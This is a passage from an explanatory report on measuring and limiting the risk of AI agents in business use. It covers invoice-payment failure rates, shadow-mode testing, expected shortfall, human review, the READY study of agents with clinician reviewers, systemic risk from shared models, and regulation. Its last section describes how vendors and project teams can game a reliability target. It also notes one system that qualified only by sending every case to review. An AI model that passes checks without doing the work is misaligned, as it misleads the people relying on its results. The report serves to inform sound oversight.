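If the AI fails with probability p, a run costs 8 + 5,000p on average. This equals the manual cost of 10 when p is 2/5,000, or 1 in 2,500. The company only needs to know whether the failure rate is above or below 1 in 2,500.

After about 7,500 independent runs without a failure, the company can be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that the AI's failure rate is below 1 in 2,500. It can collect these runs in shadow mode, where the AI processes real invoices but clerks still make the payments. This costs $8 a run on top of the manual cost, or $60,000 in total. If the AI's true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, it saves $1.50 a run, so the test pays for itself after 40,000 invoices. That takes 40 working days at 1,000 invoices a day, but about eight years at 20 a day. A small firm may therefore be right to skip the test and either keep its clerks or limit the damage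 from failures in other ways.

An AI that fails once in 10,000 runs has only a 47% chance of passing this test, so the company could plan a longer one from the start that allows up to two failures in about 15,700 runs. The longer test gives the same 95% confidence, and the same AI would pass it 79% of the time. But the company can't switch to the longer test after seeing a failure in the short one, because that would give a bad system two chances to pass.

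Varying the assumptions shows where more information would help. If a failure could cost anything from $2,000 to $20,000, the break-even rate ranges from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, and the number of clean runs needed from 3,000 to 30,000. A week spent finding out what frauds cost at similar companies might therefore be more useful than a week of further test runs.

### A limit on the worst cases

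Equal averages may not be enough for a company that couldn't survive a bad month. The company could also require the AI's 95% Expected Shortfall (ES) to be no higher than that of the manual process. For a single run, the AI's ES is 8 + 5,000p/0.05. If manual runs always cost $10, the AI meets this limit only if p is at most 1 in 50,000. Showing that would take about 150,000 clean runs.

Companies don't go bankrupt over one invoice, so the next table uses longer periods. The failure rate is 1 in 10,000, and failures are independent of each other.

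| Period | Manual cost | AI mean | AI 95% ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | $10 | $8.50 | $18 |
| One day (1,000 runs) | $10,000 | $8,500 | $13,500 |
| One month (20,000 runs) | $200,000 | $170,000 | $187,000 |

The AI fails the ES limit for a run and for a day but passes it for a month, because savings on ordinary runs offset the losses from occasional fraud. A sensible period is the time the company has to cover its losses, perhaps the month between payrolls. With a monthly limit, the AI passes if the fraud rate is below about 1 in 5,500.

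This depends on the failures being independent. A fraudster who finds a weakness in the AI will probably use it more than once. The company should therefore model dependence in several ways while keeping the average number of failures at two a month.

| How failures arrive | AI mean per month | AI 95% ES per month |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | $170,000 | $187,000 |
| In batches of 10 | $170,000 | $229,000 |
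| 200 together, in one month out of 100 | $170,000 | $360,000 |

The manual process costs $200,000 a month, so even batches of ten put the AI over the limit. The company can't tell these cases apart by testing in shadow mode, because fraudsters have no reason to exploit a system that doesn't make payments yet. It has to ask what would stop a second fraudulent payment after the first.

### Caps and manual fallbacks

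The company can reduce the risk instead of measuring it more precisely. Suppose clerks keep handling all invoices above $1,000, so that an AI failure costs at most $1,000. The break-even failure rate rises to 1 in 500, and it takes only about 1,500 clean runs to show that the AI fails less often than that. The company gives up the $2 saving on each larger invoice. A cap on each payment doesn't limit the number of bad payments, so the company also needs an automatic stop, for instance when payments to new bank accounts exceed a daily total.

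Human review raises the failure rate at which the AI breaks even, but it may not remain worth its cost. Suppose reviewers look at suspicious payments, which adds $0.50 to the average run, and catch 80% of failures before the money leaves. A run then costs $8.50 + 0.2 × $5,000p, the break-even rate is 1 in 667, and about 2,000 clean runs are enough. But if the AI's true rate is 1 in 10,000, the reviewers prevent only $0.40 of losses per run, which is less than they cost. Review is still worth having at the start, when the rate might be much higher, and the company can reconsider once it has more data. These results depend on the assumption that reviewers catch 80% of failures.

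Some agents may also act too fast and at too large a scale for people to review their actions. Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026) reports that Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, has said that relying on a human in the loop for every action an agent takes is unlikely to be realistic.

The company also needs staff to take over when the AI is switched off. If it keeps enough clerks to process 200 invoices a day, a three-day shutdown leaves a backlog of 2,400. The model should include the consequences of a shutdown, because they affect how willing managers will be to switch the AI off. A&O Shearman point out that a bank that takes systems offline to contain a cyberattack may disrupt an important service more than it has said it can tolerate.

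### READY, a method for testing agents with their reviewers

In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) turn several of these steps into a formal test. Most of them work at Scale AI, which sells AI services to businesses, so they have a commercial interest in how firms decide which agents to use. READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment) tests an agent together with the people who check its work. To decide which cases those people check, it looks for the cheapest rule that meets a reliability target.

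Their example is the auditing of patient records. An agent might have to decide whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It gives a verdict and states how confident it is, and if its confidence is below a threshold, the case goes to a clinician. The share of cases that end up right is

R = c × a + (1 − c) × h,

where c is the share of cases accepted without review, a is the share of those that are right, and h is the share of reviewed cases that end up right. A higher threshold sends more cases to clinicians, which costs more.

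Chatrath and colleagues randomly split 750 cases in half. They used the first 375 to choose a threshold for each of 16 AI systems, requiring it to beat the target by five percentage points. They added this margin because a threshold that only just meets the target on the cases used to choose it tends to do so partly by luck. They then tested each threshold, unchanged, on the other 375 cases. A system qualified only if the 95% lower confidence bound on R reached the target. Across all the targets they tried, 95% of the thresholds qualified with the margin and only 46% without it.

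To meet a target of 76% accuracy, clinicians had to review 39.2% of cases with GPT-5.4 and 29.6% with Claude Sonnet 5. The two models were almost equally accurate alone (72.8% and 72.5%), but Sonnet 5's stated confidence was a better guide to which of its verdicts were wrong. GLM-5.2 reached 76.2% with 10.9% of cases reviewed, but the lower bound on its accuracy was 72.5%, so it didn't qualify. After such a result, Chatrath and colleagues allow a new threshold only if there is a fresh set of cases to test it on.

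No clinician reviewed the cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewed cases end up right 90% of the time, and they label every result as conditional on this. They also calculate how low this accuracy could fall before a system stopped qualifying. The minimum is 67.7% for Sonnet 5, so it would still qualify if tired reviewers were much less accurate than assumed. The minimum is 89.0% for GPT-5.6-Luna, so a hospital whose clinicians get 88% right could not rely on that result.

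An organisation that wants to know whether AI raises its risk should set the target at the measured performance of its existing process. The 76% target is not such a baseline, because the study assumes that sending every case to a clinician would give 90% accuracy. Sonnet 5 and its reviewers together reach 85.6%, so they make errors in 14.4% of cases instead of 10%, while needing about 70% fewer reviews. A hospital might accept that trade-off for a retrospective audit but not for a diagnosis.

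READY also has an optional limit on tail risk, measured by Conditional Value at Risk (another name for ES). The firm chooses the measure of loss, the share of worst cases and the limit before it sees results. It then draws many random samples with replacement from its test cases and calculates the ES of each to obtain an upper confidence bound. If the losses depend on an assumed review rate or recovery cost, the firm must report the result as conditional on that assumption, not as a tested estimate of tail risk.

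This bound works badly for failures that never occurred in the test. If the invoice AI completes 7,500 clean runs, every sample drawn from them has an ES of $8 a run. A failure rate of 1 in 2,500, which the test only just excludes, would raise the ES to $48. Chatrath and colleagues ask firms to report how many cases make up the tail and to declare the evidence insufficient if there are too few. With 375 cases, for example, the worst 1% is about four. For rare failures, a firm would do better to calculate ES using the upper bound on the failure rate from the rule of three.

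### Deploying in stages

Even after a clean test in shadow mode, the company should hand over its 1,000 daily invoices in stages, and it could start with 50 a day. If the AI turned out to fail on 1 in 500 live invoices, the first month would bring about two failures and cost $10,000, compared with about 40 failures and $200,000 at full volume. The company should write down the rules for moving up or down a stage before the first stage begins, because a manager who has just announced a successful launch will find it hard to go back.

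Small stages reveal little about problems that appear only at full scale. While the AI handles 50 invoices a day, the clerks still work there and know how to do the job, but a year later most of them may have left. After each increase in the AI's workload, the company can practise shutting the AI down to find out how well the remaining staff would cope.

After a change, the company has to work out which results still hold, and Chatrath and colleagues give a useful rule for doing so. If only an assumption changes, such as the cost of a review, the company can recalculate from its existing records. If the definition of a failure changes, the company can rescore the old runs, provided it kept everything the new definition needs. If the AI, its tools or the kind of case changes, the company has to run the test again.

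Frequent updates can leave too little time for testing. At 1,000 invoices a day, a test of 7,500 runs takes 7.5 working days. At 100 a day it takes 75, so if the vendor updates its model every month, the company will never finish testing a version before the next one replaces it. The company can ask the vendor to let it stay on each version for longer, or rely on caps that work whichever version is running. Delaying an update is risky, though, if it fixes a security flaw. According to Cyprus Mail, the Bank of England expects better AI to force financial firms to update their software more often, and warns that the updates can disrupt operations.

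### When many firms rely on one model

The company sees only its own invoices, but an insurer or a financial authority has to consider what happens if the same model fails at hundreds of firms at once.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance per year of an AI failure that costs $1 million. The insurer expects claims of $10 million a year. If the failures are independent, claims exceed $20 million in fewer than one year in 500. Suppose instead that 400 of the firms use the same model, and half of their risk comes from a fault that would hit all 400 in the same year. Each firm's chance of a failure is still 1%, and the insurer still expects claims of $10 million a year, but one year in 200 brings claims of more than $400 million. None of the firms could discover this shared risk from its own records.

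Insurers call this accumulation. In an accumulation scenario, they assume that the shared event has happened and add up the claims. They don't need a probability for the event, but they need to know which customers depend on which model. A customer that uses a model through another company's software may not know which model it is.

Many financial firms share AI suppliers. Of the financial companies surveyed for Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 76% used OpenAI's models, 57% Google's and 35% Anthropic's, with many using several. These figures don't measure how much each company depends on the models. A bank that only uses a model to draft emails would lose little if the model failed. An insurer would therefore need to ask what each customer uses the model for and how long it could manage without it.

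UK Finance, a trade association for banks, notes that a precautionary shutdown of a shared service could disrupt many firms at once, as a failure could. A vendor that switches off its model after finding a dangerous flaw may be acting responsibly and still cause losses to accumulate across firms.

British authorities have taken some steps towards testing for such events. BusinessWorld's *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* reports that members of Parliament on the Treasury Committee called for AI-specific stress tests of the financial system and accused regulators of taking a "wait and see" approach. Breeden (2026) rejected that description in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) warned that AI was connecting financial firms more closely through shared technologies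 and providers.

The Bank will include a frontier AI scenario in its 2027 test of how firms cope with cyberattacks and disrupted services, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The test will examine how individual institutions and the whole sector respond and restore services. The authorities also planned an exercise for December 2026 on coordinating their own response to several AI-related incidents at once. Like a single firm's drills, these exercises can show how long recovery takes and which services fail together, but not how likely such incidents are.

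The Bank is separately studying herding, where trading agents react to a shock in the same way and make it worse. CNA's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* reports that the Bank is working on this with authorities in other countries. A single firm's tests can't measure herding. If one agent's sales after a shock push the price down by 0.1%, the firm will reasonably conclude that its agent is harmless. But if 50 firms use similar agents, their combined sales may push the price down by 5%, which could trigger further sales. PYMNTS's *Bank of England Probes AI Threats to UK Financial Stability* reports that the simulations could also explore what goals trading agents should have.

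The Bank's next system-wide exploratory exercise may also cover AI. Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) cites unnamed people who said in October that officials were discussing the idea but had not decided.

### What the law requires

The AI laws that deal most directly with risk modelling apply to companies that develop the most capable models, not to the firms that use them. In the EU, a code of practice sets out how providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk can meet their duties under the AI Act. Under Measure 3.3, providers that have signed the code should model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods. Jackson and colleagues point out that the code doesn't define these methods and that specialists don't agree on what they are. A provider could therefore use a Bayesian network, a set of scenarios with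 expert estimates, or something simpler, and a regulator would have little basis for calling any of them inadequate.

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, but it too largely lets them choose the method. Illinois's SB 315 adds audits of frontier developers. These laws don't require a company that pays invoices with AI to estimate anything, and they wouldn't provide the failure rate for its own invoices.

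A firm that uses AI still has the duties of its own industry. UK regulators are consulting until February 2027 on proposed cyber risk guidance for banks, insurers and some other financial firms. A&O Shearman explain that the guidance would clarify how existing duties on operational resilience and outside suppliers apply to cyber risk, without creating new rules. It would also influence how supervisors judge whether senior managers took reasonable steps to protect their firms. A dated register of inputs and a written decision rule would be useful evidence of such steps, even though the guidance doesn't ask for a scenario model.

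### Who checks the model and what suppliers disclose

The person who checks the model should gain nothing from its approval. This rules out the vendor, the project team, and probably any consultant who hopes to be hired for the installation. A large firm can use its internal auditors, while a small one might exchange reviews with another company in the same trade.

For READY, Chatrath and colleagues want an independent reviewer to check that the test cases represent real work, that others can reproduce the scoring and the runs, that the agent could not see the answers, and that nobody used the held-out cases to choose the threshold. These checks also apply to the invoice test. The reviewer should concentrate on the inputs that could reverse the decision. For the invoice system, these are the $5,000 figure, which comes from three past frauds, and the assumption that failures are independent.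 A 5% error in the cost of an AI run would not change much.

Some of the necessary facts are known only to the supplier, so the company should ask for them in the contract:

- how many tests the supplier ran, on what kinds of cases, and how many failed
- advance notice of every change to the model, and the right to stay on the old version or go back to it
- a record of outages and serious incidents, including those at other customers
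- the names of the other companies whose models or computers the service depends on.

The last item can change the whole assessment, because if the invoice AI and the fraud detector that checks it come from different vendors but run on the same model, the company has less protection than it paid for. A supplier may refuse to disclose details that would help attackers. Jackson and colleagues favour tiered disclosure, in which some readers see more than others. For example, the supplier could show its full test results to an independent reviewer and give customers a summary. If it won't show them to anyone, the company can still run its own tests and set its caps as though the supplier had no results.

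### How people can game a target

A numerical target gives people a reason to reach the number without reducing the risk, and one of the easiest ways is to repeat the test. An AI that fails on average once in 2,500 runs has a 5% chance of passing a test that requires 7,500 clean runs. If a vendor tests ten slightly different versions, all with that failure rate, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes. If the company sees only the successful test, it can't tell that version from a good one. It should ask for a list of every test the vendor started, or run the final test itself on invoices the vendor has never seen.

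A project team can also change what the number measures. It might leave handwritten invoices out of the test, count a double payment as a "delay" because the supplier will probably return the money, or choose the period and the model of dependence that put ES below the limit. In the tables above, the same AI passes with a monthly period and independent failures, and fails with a daily period or with batches of ten. Because none of these choices is dishonest in itself, the company has to make them before it knows which ones favour the AI.

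An organisation that checks only whether an AI system qualified in a test could buy one that does none of the work, even if the test was run honestly. In the READY study, Gemini 3.1 Pro qualified with a reliability of 90%, the highest of the 16 systems, but only because all its cases went to a clinician. Chatrath and colleagues mark this result as "not a deployment" and compare systems by the share of cases that needed review.

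Paying people according to later losses helps with frequent failures. If the project manager's bonus depends on approval by June, a fraud in October costs the manager nothing, so the company might hold back part of the bonus for two years. But a failure that occurs in one month out of 100 has a 79% chance of not happening in that time. For losses this rare, the company has to judge the manager by the quality of the safeguards, because the results will usually look good even if the safeguards are poor.
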